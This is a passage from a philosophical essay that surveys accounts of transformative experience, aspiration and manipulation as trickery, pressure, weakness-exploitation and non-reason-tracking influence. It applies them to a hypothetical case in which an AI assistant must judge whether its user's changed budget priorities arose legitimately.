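The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't assess an experience that will change their values before they have it. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a minor example. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a first child is transformative in both ways.

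Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value. For an act *a*, this is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where the sum covers each possible outcome *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if she does *a*, and V(o) is how much she values it. Someone deciding whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her can't fill in V(o). Paul's claim is that she has no rational basis for even a rough figure. More cautious rules don't help. "Maximin", for example, recommends the act whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would need to know the values to apply it. And if the child changes her preferences, the V she used to make the decision may not be the V she has afterwards.

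A woman deciding whether to have a child could look up how satisfied other parents are. Paul replies that it seems bizarre for a woman who has always wanted a child to ignore her own wishes and follow the averages, as this approach would require.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about an experience before they have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives someone at least some evidence about parenthood. In another reply, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look without knowing what one will see. Paul answers that someone who looks because others had a good experience isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like for her.

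That answer is fair, but it shows how narrow her conclusion is. She argues only against one popular way of deciding to have a child, and doesn't claim that parents' love for their children is suspect because they couldn't assess it in advance. Paul even proposes that a person can rationally choose such an experience in order to discover what it is like and who they will become. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people could at least be reasonable about such decisions by approaching them gradually and keeping a way out, as couples do when they live together before marrying.

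People don't choose all of their transformative experiences. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2020) argue that we are open to such experiences because we are vulnerable, dependent and subject to affliction, and that many of them build up slowly. If the director's brother had lost his home, she might have come to care about homelessness without choosing to or hearing any argument. It would be odd for an AI to hold this change against her.

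### Aspiration

Callard is more optimistic than Paul that people can change their values rationally. She calls the process of working to care about something new "aspiration." In *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016), she explains it by introducing a new kind of reason, a proleptic reason, which a person acts on with only a partial, anticipatory grasp of the value she hopes to appreciate fully later.

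Callard's main example is a music class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names two of the students Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't care whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would turn down any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. She can't yet say what she hopes to find in music. According to Callard, Jane's reason has one side that appeals to the person she is now and another that only the person she is trying to become will fully see.

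This is how Callard avoids the dilemma about new values. Jane's love of music doesn't follow from what she valued before, yet she acquired it through her own work. Her early efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the listener she is trying to become. Jane's present desires can still explain why she goes to class, so Callard isn't claiming that the future causes the past.

Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because he liked being outside and clearing his mind. Running got easier, he noticed more to like about it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and the balance between them shifted. Another review, *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that Callard has replaced a partial grasp of a reason with two reasons, one unrelated to aspiration and one the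 person doesn't have.

Callard and Katsafanas both describe people who rationally come to love something for its own sake without anyone arguing them into it. The dispute over proleptic reasons therefore matters little for legitimacy, though the critics may be right about them.

Aspiration alone would not be a safe test, though. A recruit might sense something valuable in a cult's teaching and work hard to appreciate it. Once she was a full believer, she would judge that her early efforts had succeeded. Callard rules out some cases of this kind by holding that people can aspire only to what is good, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. An AI that adopted that condition would no longer have a content-neutral test.

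### Appeals to feeling

Moral persuasion often involves asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Golden Rule as an example and says it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even when they rely more on feelings than on facts. Imagining a farm's bad conditions from the inside might make the director take seriously something she had known for years.

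Imagination can mislead the director too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience describes David Velleman's distinction between imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz and imagining *being* Napoleon. If the advocate asks the director to picture herself in a shed for a year, she may imagine a person's boredom and humiliation, which hens may not feel. She may also overlook things that bother a hen but wouldn't bother her. She can correct both mistakes by learning facts about hens.

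So an AI could assess an appeal to feeling without treating the feeling itself as a fault. It could ask whether the picture was accurate, and whether the director was free to imagine a homeless person's night in a doorway as vividly as a hen's year in a shed. It could ask both questions without assuming that hens matter more or less than homeless people, and both would apply equally to an advocate for the homeless.

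### Children, teaching and indoctrination

The strict test, which counts values as legitimate only if they come from rational persuasion, has its worst problem with children. A three-year-old learns to share because adults show her how, praise her when she does it and insist when she doesn't. Nobody could have argued her into it, because she had hardly any values to argue from. Her first values would therefore fail the test, and any value later argued for on the basis of them would rest on illegitimate premises. Making an exception for childhood would concede that some legitimate values don't come from argument.

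Deliberately shaping children's values is an old and respectable practice. *Constructive Alignment* traces it to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desires through habit. Callard says that parents and teachers usually assist a person's own efforts to acquire values rather than replace them. But sometimes parents have to decide before a child can take part. Parents of a deaf child usually have to choose before she is three whether she gets a cochlear implant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whichever life she grows up in, she may be unable to judge what the other would have been worth to her. Her later contentment with her parents' choice is therefore little evidence that it was right.

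Since all upbringing involves some non-rational influence, philosophers of education have looked for a narrower way to distinguish indoctrination from teaching. Some define indoctrination by its method, such as using drill, repetition or punishment in place of reasons. But children learn multiplication tables by drill, and few people consider that indoctrination. Others define it by the teacher's aim. Ivan Snook held that teachers indoctrinate when they intend their pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. This seems to leave out sincere zealots, who may be convinced that they are giving their pupils excellent evidence.

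Antony Flew thought that indoctrination concerns doctrines that are false or not known to be true. But a teacher can drum sound chemistry into pupils in a way that leaves them unable to question it. Others identify indoctrination by its result, a closed mind. But results depend on pupils as well as teachers. A stubborn child may become dogmatic after excellent teaching, and an independent child may leave a fanatical school with an open mind.

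Tests of aim and content are little use to the director's AI, which can't observe anyone's aim and isn't supposed to judge which values are correct. Tests of method and result are more promising, and the result may be easier to observe because the AI can see how the director reacts when someone gives her a reason to reconsider. This leaves open whether a good reaction makes up for a bad history.

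The philosopher of education Douglas Yacek proposes aspiration as a guide for education that transforms people, because the learner sees the change as expanding her own agency. But students who direct their own education may still change in ways they never chose. Jennifer Morton, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that students may enter an elite university with no wish to preserve the status quo and graduate with an interest in protecting their new group.

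### Directing and correcting the change

Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change mainly by how far the person directed it and how far she could slow, stop or redirect it. According to Ammann, Daniel had what Callard calls proleptic reasons to listen to jazz, and he could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its techniques then undermined her control. Ammann offers this criterion as a starting point, allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and wants to test the criterion on parenting and education.

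The two parts of the criterion lead to different conclusions about Finley, whose love of jazz began with a recommender system. Finley directed very little of the process. The company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and the feed may have encouraged compulsive watching. But Finley could have closed the app. That option matters less than it seems, because people don't try to stop a change they haven't noticed, and those who do notice may already have changed too much to want to stop. Elsa, for example, might have been free to leave in her third month but had no desire to. So it matters whether someone knew what was happening early enough to judge it by her original values.

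A person can also choose to give up control that she would have later. In a case from Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

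Parfit's Russian can still become a conservative, but he has stopped his later self from acting on the change. If he does change his mind, his wife will be in much the same position as the director's AI, holding an old instruction from someone who now wants something else. She can use Ammann's criterion to judge whether the change was legitimate, but not whether the younger man was entitled to bind the older one. Advance directives for people with dementia raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the patients have truly become different people, holding them to their earlier preferences is like holding them to a stranger's.

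Other people bind themselves in order to change. A reader suggested to Ammann that some value changes could be acceptable even though nobody can correct them midway, and compared them to crossing a hanging bridge that is dangerous to stop on. Ammann saw the appeal but was reluctant to give up the criterion, even though it would sometimes rule out good changes. For instance, it would reject a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She may be too strict about people who choose to give up their own ability to back out. Someone who enters a month of residential treatment for addiction, knowing that they will want to leave in the first week, has directed the change about as fully as anyone can.

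The three-year-old who learns to share fails both parts of the criterion, since she neither chose the lesson nor could have stopped it. One could save the criterion by asking whether her upbringing left her able to question the value when she was older. But the criterion would then be testing the result, and would have the same weakness that such tests have in education.

A better test may be whether somebody or something took away control the person would otherwise have had. The cult took away Elsa's control. A director whose values changed after her brother lost his home wouldn't have controlled the change either, but nothing would have taken over her judgement. A small child has little control to lose, though her parents can wrong her by preventing that control from developing.

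Version E looks legitimate on this reading. The director freely chose to visit the farm, and went back after the first visit had shown her what it was like. She approached the experience gradually and could have stopped at any point, much as Ullmann-Margalit recommends, though she probably didn't plan it that way. The AI might be able to learn from her calendar who arranged the visits. If the advocate had sent her to the worst farm in the county and told her it was typical, the AI would have reason to worry about the selection and the lie, but not about the lack of argument.

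Version F is harder to judge because the director chose to watch videos, but the app picked each one to hold her attention. People don't always want to see more of what holds their attention. For example, many drivers slow down to look at a car crash without wanting to see more crashes. Each farm clip also took the place of something else, which made it harder for her to notice what she was missing. She could have closed the app, but she had no reason to think that her priorities were at stake.

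Her viewing history would help the AI more than her email would. She had started to direct the process if, by the fourth week, she was searching for information about farming herself and reading what farmers had to say, but not if she only ever watched the next clip. Even in that case, the feed had much less control over her than the cult had over Elsa, so Ammann's criterion supports doubting version F but not rejecting it outright.

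The criterion also has trouble with version D. The director could have stopped meeting the forger whenever she liked, and could have asked him anything. To count this change as illegitimate, we have to say she wasn't really directing it, because she would have changed course if she had known the studies were fake. That is plausible, but the criterion then needs an account of deception to classify even the clearest case.

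Rational persuasion is therefore not necessary for legitimate value change. A more defensible test requires only that the person could weigh reasons for and against the value, during the change or later, and that nothing had disabled her ability to do so. Someone could instead defend the strict test by stretching "rational persuasion" to include the farm visits, Jane's symphonies and a parent's example, on the grounds that each can reveal real reasons. But the AI would then have to decide which experiences reveal real reasons, so it would be judging the person's values after all. If the AI finds no argument behind the director's new value, it would still need evidence that something had deceived her or worn her down before concluding that the change was illegitimate.

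## Manipulation as trickery, pressure and the use of weaknesses

Philosophers who doubt that manipulation bypasses reason usually explain it as trickery, like the forger's in version D, or as pressure, like the nightly calls in version C. On either account, the director could think hard about farm animals for all six weeks and still be manipulated.

### Leading someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) gives the most influential trickery account. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting.

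Beliefs should be true, and the ones a person attends to should be relevant to her situation. A charity can therefore manipulate donors without lying, by failing to mention that most of their money goes on overheads. Desires should match what the person herself believes she has most reason to do. Satan tries to make Christ's desires depart from those beliefs by reminding him, as he fasts in the wilderness, that he could turn the stones into bread. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knew what he wanted, so his sulking gives her no new information. He is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should.

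This explains Iago's manipulation better than the idea of bypassing reason does, because Othello reasons a great deal. He treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence that Desdemona is unfaithful, and works himself into a rage that would make some sense if she were. Iago drops hints that make innocent things look like evidence, then exploits the jealousy that follows. On Noggle's account, Othello's belief falls short because it is false, and his jealousy falls short because it depends on that belief.

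Gaslighting is similar. The gaslighter convinces someone that she can't trust her own judgement. If that were true, she would be sensible to rely on somebody else, so she may be reasoning well from a false view of herself. An AI could easily make things worse by asking her whether it should keep to her earlier instructions, because she would say that her earlier judgement was worthless.

Claudia Mills proposed a simpler account a year before Noggle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing that they are bad. The forger in version D does exactly that. Noggle thinks the two accounts nearly coincide about beliefs, but he points out that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all, as when Hansel sulks.

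Noggle's account also doesn't condemn any method as such. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail to make a listener sad enough to give their suffering its due weight. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and doesn't consider it manipulative. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker wanted the listener to give the suffering more weight than the speaker thought it deserved. So the account allows honest appeals to feeling, but only because its test is whether the speaker means to move the listener toward what the speaker thinks is the right response.

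### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill considers Noggle's account almost right but makes several changes. She counts an influence as manipulation only if it succeeds and acts fairly directly on the target's mind, so a father who changes his daughter's mind by slipping her ecstasy has not manipulated her. She also excludes plain lying and intimidation, and admits that this exclusion is ad hoc.

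Barnhill's most interesting revision concerns self-interest. In another of her fictional White House cases, Karl Rove tells George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves an invasion for that reason. Barnhill stipulates that Rove knows this is a terrible reason to invade a country, but she thinks he has only advised Bush, not manipulated him. Janice's father, however, does manipulate her when he makes her feel too guilty to go to Brazil. Both men push someone away from the ideal, but Rove does so by making Bush too selfish, whereas the father makes Janice not selfish enough.

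On Barnhill's account, manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or probably aren't in the present context. Barnhill focuses on the kind of failing rather than on whether the target acts against her own interests, because manipulation can lead people to do things that are good for them. For example, a nurse might manipulate a stubborn patient into taking his heart medicine by flirting with him.

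Barnhill may well be right about how people use the word, but the clause would mislead the director's AI. An advocate who made the director feel far too guilty about hens would be manipulating her, but a consultant who made her so greedy that she spent the budget on her own salary might not be, because greed usually serves the greedy person's interests. The AI would have at least as much reason to distrust the greed as the guilt. Excluding lying is also awkward, because the forger in version D may count only as a liar. An AI that used Barnhill's definition would have to check for lies separately.

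### Whose ideals?

Noggle knew that his account depends on ideals nobody can fully state. There is no procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a decision, and reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. For his standard, he considered what is actually ideal and what the target thinks is ideal for her, but chose what the influencer thinks is ideal for her.

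His first reason was that manipulation should work like lying, and someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if the statement turns out to be true. His second was that a rule against manipulation is useless unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and someone influencing another person at least knows what he himself thinks is ideal.

These are good reasons for anyone writing rules for influencers. But they imply that a sincere zealot never manipulates anyone as long as he is trying to bring people closer to what he believes is true. Noggle accepts this, and says that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively, although he may be doing something worse than a cynic who only pretends to be racist.

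*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) quotes Jason Hanna's example of a cult leader who recruits people by the usual tactics and sincerely thinks that they help recruits see the truth. Hanna doesn't think the leader's sincerity should clear him of manipulation, and recommends an objective standard.

Version C shows what the disagreement means for the AI. Suppose the advocate believes that shame is the right response to the director's budget. Now suppose instead that he is a hired campaigner who says the same words every evening but thinks her budget is decent. On Noggle's account of emotions, only the campaigner manipulates her, so the AI would have to find out what the caller believed.

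That would be very hard. Noggle gives the example of Smith making Jones angry. To decide whether this was manipulation, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that society should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation and mostly give up on blaming others for theirs. The director's AI has probably never met the advocate, whereas Noggle says the people best placed to recognise a manipulator are his friends and family.

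#### Can the AI infer what the influencer thought?

Dunstan defends Noggle's choice and offers two ways round the difficulty. One is to look for techniques that nobody can use sincerely. His example is "love bombing", in which members of a cult shower a newcomer with affection so that he quickly comes to trust them. If the affection were real, it wouldn't stop once he had joined. So the leader is deceiving recruits about the affection, even if he believes his doctrine.

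This is useful because an AI could notice that the affection stopped without having an opinion about the doctrine. But it works only for techniques that involve pretence, and the advocate in version C doesn't pretend anything. Dunstan tries to extend the argument to conditioning. He says that a leader who conditions his followers to obey would have to admit, if he were objective, that he had made their desires less ideal. A real zealot wouldn't admit this, and overruling him would still mean using Hanna's standard.

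The other suggestion is to infer intentions from conduct, as people do when a man denies being racist but avoids everyone of another race. Dunstan imagines a television preacher who has warned for ten years that the world is about to end, and has grown rich selling survival gear to her audience. Nobody can prove that she is insincere, but the evidence suggests it. The AI could look for signs that the advocate profits from the director's change of heart. Such signs would be limited evidence of insincerity, since many people who work for animal charities are both paid and sincere.

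Dunstan also extends the account to recklessness. A busy waiter who assures a customer that the soup is vegan, without knowing whether it is, hasn't exactly lied, but Dunstan still counts him as manipulative because he made no effort to avoid misleading her. The extension would cover an advocate who passes on studies he never checked, but not the sincere caller in version C, who may be taking great care to produce what he considers the right amount of shame.

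#### Can the AI avoid judging the values?

With an objective standard, the AI would no longer have to know what the advocate was thinking, but it would have to know how much shame the director should feel about the budget. The test would then no longer be content-neutral, as with the looser accounts of bypassing.

Dunstan objects to the objective standard for a different reason. Doctors once taught their apprentices in good faith that health depends on a balance of four humours. The theory was false, so by the objective standard they were manipulating their apprentices. Religions contradict one another, so at least some sincere believers would be manipulating everyone they converted. Dunstan finds this absurd. It would be absurd to accuse honest teachers of manipulation, but the director's AI isn't accusing anyone. An apprentice's beliefs deserve less trust if they depend on a false theory,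 however honest his teacher was.

Dunstan's own compromise is to treat the standards as objective but leave their application open. Everyone should believe what is true, attend to what is relevant and feel what is appropriate, but people can reasonably disagree about what that requires in a given case. This rules out eccentrics such as his Casanova, who thinks the ideal belief is whichever one his current love finds attractive. It doesn't settle the director's case, because she and her critics could agree that emotions should be appropriate and still disagree completely about which emotions are appropriate towards hens.

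Noggle dismissed the option of using the target's own standards, but it is worth reconsidering here. He rejected it partly because an influencer may not know those standards, and the director's AI has worked with her for months and may know hers well. Her standards for emotions don't help, because they changed along with her values, but her standards for *evidence* probably stayed the same. At no time in the six weeks would she have agreed to base her budget on experiments that never took place.

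### Checking only the facts

This suggests a narrower test. The AI could ask only whether the director's emotions and values depend on a false factual premise, not whether they are fitting. In version D, it doesn't matter whose standard the AI uses, because the studies were fake, the forger knew it, and the director would have thrown them out if she had known.

The test can also deal with some emotions. Noggle holds that an emotion falls short of its ideal if the belief behind it is false, as Othello's jealousy does. The AI can likewise say that the director's horror at an invented experiment is misplaced without deciding how much horror a real one would deserve. The test would apply in the same way to a forger who made up studies about hostels.

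The test also doesn't depend on whether anyone is guilty of manipulation. If the advocate in version D had got the studies from a colleague and believed them, he would not be manipulating the director by Noggle's standard. Her new value would still have the same fault, and the AI would still find it by looking up the studies.

A false premise matters only if the value depends on it. Everybody believes some false things, and a wrong date in a report on poultry farming would hardly discredit the director's new view. If she had already read several genuine studies and the forged ones only repeated their findings, she might have reached the same view without the forgeries. To judge this, the AI would need to know roughly what she read, in what order, and what she concluded from it.

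The line between facts and values isn't sharp either. "Many of these hens have broken bones" is a checkable factual claim. "These hens are miserable" is a claim about what the hens feel, which researchers can investigate but may not settle. "These hens are treated cruelly" contains a moral judgement. An AI that called the second claim false because it was unproven would be taking a side without noticing. The test is safest when the AI applies it only to fairly plain falsehoods, such as an invented experiment or quotation.

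With this restriction, the test is content-neutral and an AI could apply it, but it covers only some of what Noggle wanted to explain. It does not cover Hansel's sulking, and probably not the charity's silence about its overheads. It also does not cover version C, since the advocate there has no new facts, true or false.

### Pressure

Noggle's original account doesn't easily cover pressure. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery, and it isn't obvious that they give anyone a faulty belief or emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk makes this one of his main objections to the account.

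Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a case that the trickery account misses. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug and makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. The encyclopedia's entry presents this as an early version of the pressure account, in which manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

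Joel Feinberg describes a similar scale with more steps, running from outright compulsion through coercion and coercive pressure to manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He puts the line between forcing someone to act and merely getting her to act around manipulation and persuasion, without saying exactly where. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver focus on the influencer's aim. In their view, influence becomes manipulative when he no longer mainly wants to convince someone in good faith and instead tries to get her assent by pressing on whatever he thinks will move her.

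That fits version C very well. The advocate tells the director that he will go on until she gives in, so the AI wouldn't have to guess his aim if it knew what he had said. It could also judge the pressure without knowing how much hens matter, by finding out how often he called, whether she asked him to stop, and what she had to put up with each time she refused. It would reach the same verdict about an advocate for the homeless who did the same. The pressure account is much more content-neutral than an objective account of trickery.

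But pressure alone can't be enough to make an influence manipulative. Janice's father pressured her all weekend to return the money she had embezzled, and Barnhill doesn't count that as manipulation. The encyclopedia's entry mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the other person has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. He is overdoing it, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. If the honest advocate in version A had rung every evening with a new study, he would have been a nuisance. The AI would need to find out whether the director had found his studies convincing or had just got tired of arguing.

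Pressure can also change what people do without changing their values. The patient agrees to take the drug but still isn't convinced that he should. People pressured in this way often go back to their old ways when the pressure stops. If the director had moved the money only to get some peace in the evenings, her values wouldn't have changed. But in version C she ends up believing what she says, and the pressure account doesn't explain how.

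She may have given in because she was too tired to go on resisting. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulators can exploit ego depletion, the supposed wearing down of self-control through use, so that people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Or she may have given in first and come to believe afterwards, as people sometimes value an option more once they have chosen it. Or she may have resisted for five weeks because the advocate was right and she didn't want to admit it. Only the first two explanations give the AI a reason to doubt her new value.

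### What counts as a weakness

In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow tried to cover both trickery and pressure in one definition of manipulation. He first defined attempted manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, pressure, or playing on a supposed weakness. He then dropped pressure as a separate item because he thought it was manipulative only when the person applying it targeted a weakness that they expected would make the other person unable to resist.

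Rudinow's main example, which Barnhill retells, is about a man called Jones. As he is about to leave for his weekly poker game, his wife appears in a see-through nightie and begins to seduce him. Jones accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she cheerfully admits it. She hasn't deceived or threatened him. Rudinow thinks she is manipulating him because she is using his desire for sex, which she expects he can't resist.

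Rudinow's account is particularly relevant to value change because, according to Barnhill, he reserves "manipulation" for motivating someone in a way that the influencer presumes will change her goals. Motivating her in line with the goals she already has doesn't count. Lying to the director about which hostel is cheapest therefore wouldn't be manipulation, but both the forger in version D and the caller in version C were trying to give her a new goal.

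The account then depends on what counts as a weakness. Barnhill's examples include vanity, gullibility, low self-esteem and a tendency to feel too guilty, but also "just tender-heartedness". She defines a weakness as a trait that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest. This again raises the question of whose ideals to use. Whether the director's compassion for farm animals is a weakness depends on how much the animals matter. It is a strength that her old priorities left unused if they matter a great deal, but a weakness that any advocate could exploit with a photograph if they matter very little.

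A strength can also become a weakness in the wrong setting. Barnhill describes a member of Congress who overwhelms her audience with acronyms and obscure programmes, then shows an alarming chart that seems to make sense of it all. Wanting to make sense of things is normally a good trait, but the speaker has created a situation in which it misleads people.

One could try to define weakness without reference to values by asking whether the trait would have helped a caller whatever cause he favoured. Exhaustion passes this test, because at eleven at night after a long week the director would find it harder to resist a campaign for hens, for hostels or for a new opera house. So do gullibility and biases such as being swayed more by survival rates than by the equivalent death rates. Compassion doesn't pass, because it would help a caller who spoke for hens or homeless people much more than one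 who wanted the opera house.

Loneliness and grief are harder to classify. If the advocate was the only person who called the director all winter, she might have agreed with him so that he would keep calling, and would then have agreed with a caller who had a different cause. But a woman who has lost her brother may also understand better what it is like to be helpless. Grief can make people easier to exploit and can also teach them something, sometimes around the same time. The AI would have to know which was happening, and it couldn't tell from her calendar.

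Another flaw in the test is that open-mindedness also helps any caller who has good arguments, but exhaustion helps callers with bad arguments just as much. So the AI can't identify a weakness just from how easily the director was persuaded. It would need to know whether she could still tell a good argument from a bad one and reject the bad one.

### Giving in against one's better judgement

Rudinow's definition covers both deceiving someone and playing on her weakness, and it is reasonable to ask what the two have in common. In 1996 Noggle was reluctant to call Rudinow's cases manipulation. He compared them to herding cattle, and said manipulation in his sense was more like riding a horse. He later changed his mind and looked for something that trickery and pressure share.

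Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery makes her adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Manipulative pressure works only if she acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. Suppose a father thinks, all things considered, that his daughter shouldn't have a new phone. She nags him for a fortnight and he buys her one, still thinking that he shouldn't. She has made giving in so tempting that he acts against his judgement, without deceiving him about anything. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) develops this into a full theory, the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake.

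In cases of pressure, this neatly solves the problem of whose ideals to use, because the father's choice is a mistake by his own standards. An AI that served him would only need to know that he had judged one thing best and done another, not whether teenagers should have phones or what his daughter was thinking.

Whether pressure works this way is disputed. Shlomo Cohen, who thinks manipulation has no strict definition, has questioned the claim about akrasia, and the encyclopedia's entry leaves open whether that claim will convince people. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a September 2026 issue of four articles by Noggle and Cohen on manipulation.

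The patient who takes the drug to please his doctor is one reason to doubt the Mistake Account. He may have thought it over and decided that staying on good terms with the doctor was worth taking a drug he didn't much want. If so, he acted on his better judgement and, on this account, made no mistake. A defender of the account could reply that the doctor didn't manipulate him but only made refusing less attractive, as someone does with a mild threat. But then one of the standard examples of manipulative pressure no longer counts as manipulation. The defender could instead say that the patient overestimated how much the doctor's mood mattered. The mistake would then be a faulty belief, and showing that it was faulty requires saying how much a doctor's mood should matter.

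Lasting changes of value are a bigger problem for the AI's purposes. Akratic action leaves a person's better judgement unchanged. The father who put the new phone on his credit card still thinks he shouldn't have bought it, and would say so if asked the next morning. Suppose the director had written to a colleague in week five, "I'm going to move the money, just so that he stops ringing." The Mistake Account would describe this accurately, but her values wouldn't have changed. The AI could ask her, away from the telephone, what she really wanted done with the budget.

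By week six in version C, she no longer has that better judgement to go back to. She thinks that hens matter more and acts accordingly, so her final order isn't akratic. A defender could say that the mistake happened earlier. Perhaps she kept answering the telephone when she thought she shouldn't, or dwelt on accusations she had already decided were unfair. That is quite possible, and the AI might find evidence of it in what she wrote at the time. But it would show only that a mistake helped produce the new value. People also come to good values by mistake, for instance by staying too late at a party and meeting someone who changes their life.

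The defender could also say that her new judgement is the mistake, because constant shaming has given her a faulty view of what matters. That would be trickery in Noggle's broad sense, which doesn't require a false belief about the facts. But we again need a standard to call her view faulty. It could be the advocate's, which the AI doesn't know, or the correct one, which the AI isn't supposed to assume. The Mistake Account avoids this difficulty only while the target still disagrees with what she is doing.

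### Verdicts on the six versions

The table shows the results of Noggle's original test and of the parts of these accounts that an AI could apply without deciding how much hens matter. "Weakness" here means only something that would have helped any caller.

| Version | Trickery by the influencer's own standards | False factual premise | Pressure | Use of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open argument | No | No | No | No |
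| B: selected truths | Yes, if he thought the missing facts were relevant | Only if the selection left her with a false belief | No | Perhaps a bias |
| C: nightly shaming | Only if he thought her shame was excessive | No | Yes | Yes, if the calls wore her out |
| D: forged studies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E: farm visits | No | No | No | No |
| F: video feed | No | No, if the clips were accurate | No | Perhaps |

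The accounts handle version D better than any definition in terms of bypassing, because they place the fault in the forged studies. The forger may sincerely believe that her new value about hens is right and that she is better off for having it. On Noggle's account he has still manipulated her, because he tried to give her beliefs that he knew were false. Dunstan holds that one such failing is enough for manipulation, even if the influencer thinks he has improved his target in other ways.

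Version C is less settled. The advocate clearly pressured her, but Rudinow and Noggle would both want to know how the pressure affected her. If she was exhausted, or gave in before she agreed, the AI has some reason to think her new value came from the pressure and not from anything the advocate said. If she slept well, argued back every evening and eventually decided he had a point, the calls may have been rude but not manipulative. The AI might be able to tell from her messages during those weeks and from whether she kept defending the new priority after he stopped calling.

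Versions A and E pass every test, as they should. Version F also passes most of them, which is less reassuring. Nobody was trying to lead the director astray, and if the clips showed real farms, she may not have formed any false beliefs. The best case against the feed is that it used her habit of watching whatever held her attention. That habit would have worked equally well for clips on any subject, so it is a weakness in the narrow sense. But under Rudinow's definition, someone must suppose that she has the weakness and use it to change her goals, and the company only wanted her to keep watching.

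## Manipulation as influence that does not track reasons

In version F nobody lied to the director or pressured her. The video feed seems objectionable because the app would have shown her whatever kept her watching, whether or not it gave her a reason to change her mind. Several philosophers have defined manipulation as influence that, like the feed's, doesn't track reasons.

A working thermometer tracks the temperature of a room. It reads 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees, and it would read lower if the room were colder. A thermometer stuck at 20 does not track the temperature, even when it happens to be right.

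### What the influencer cares about

In 2018 Gorin defined manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The target may reason well throughout. *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an earlier working draft by Gorin, gives the example of Carlos, who tells his boss at a party that her reorganisation of the company's distribution was brilliant. Carlos means it, but he has just had a worrying performance review and would have said the same if he had thought her incompetent. If his boss has good reason to accept what he tells her, Gorin would call that "normative luck".

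Gorin contrasts people like Carlos with an honest persuader who realises halfway through an argument that it is unsound. The honest persuader will normally stop, even if his listener hasn't noticed the mistake and is about to agree, because he wants her to agree for good reasons. A manipulator who is winning has no motive to stop. The director's AI could look for this difference by checking, for example, whether the advocate would have told her if researchers had withdrawn one of his studies in week three. An absence of corrections proves little, though, since he may have had nothing to correct.

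Well-meaning manipulators are harder for this account to explain. Suppose a doctor frames survival figures to get a patient to have an operation he needs. She would stop if she decided he didn't need it, so her aim does track his reasons. Gorin still counts this as manipulation, because the doctor chose the wording only for its effect, and the wording has no bearing on whether the patient should have the operation.

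Klenk's definition doesn't require the failure to be deliberate. On his account, a manipulator influences someone without caring whether his method reveals reasons to her. *Interpersonal Manipulation* breaks this down into two conditions that an influencer has to meet to avoid manipulating:

- If his method had not revealed reasons to the other person, he would have chosen a different one.
- Any method he had chosen would have revealed reasons to her.

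A method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what reasons support because she recognises those reasons. Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this, just as an argument can.

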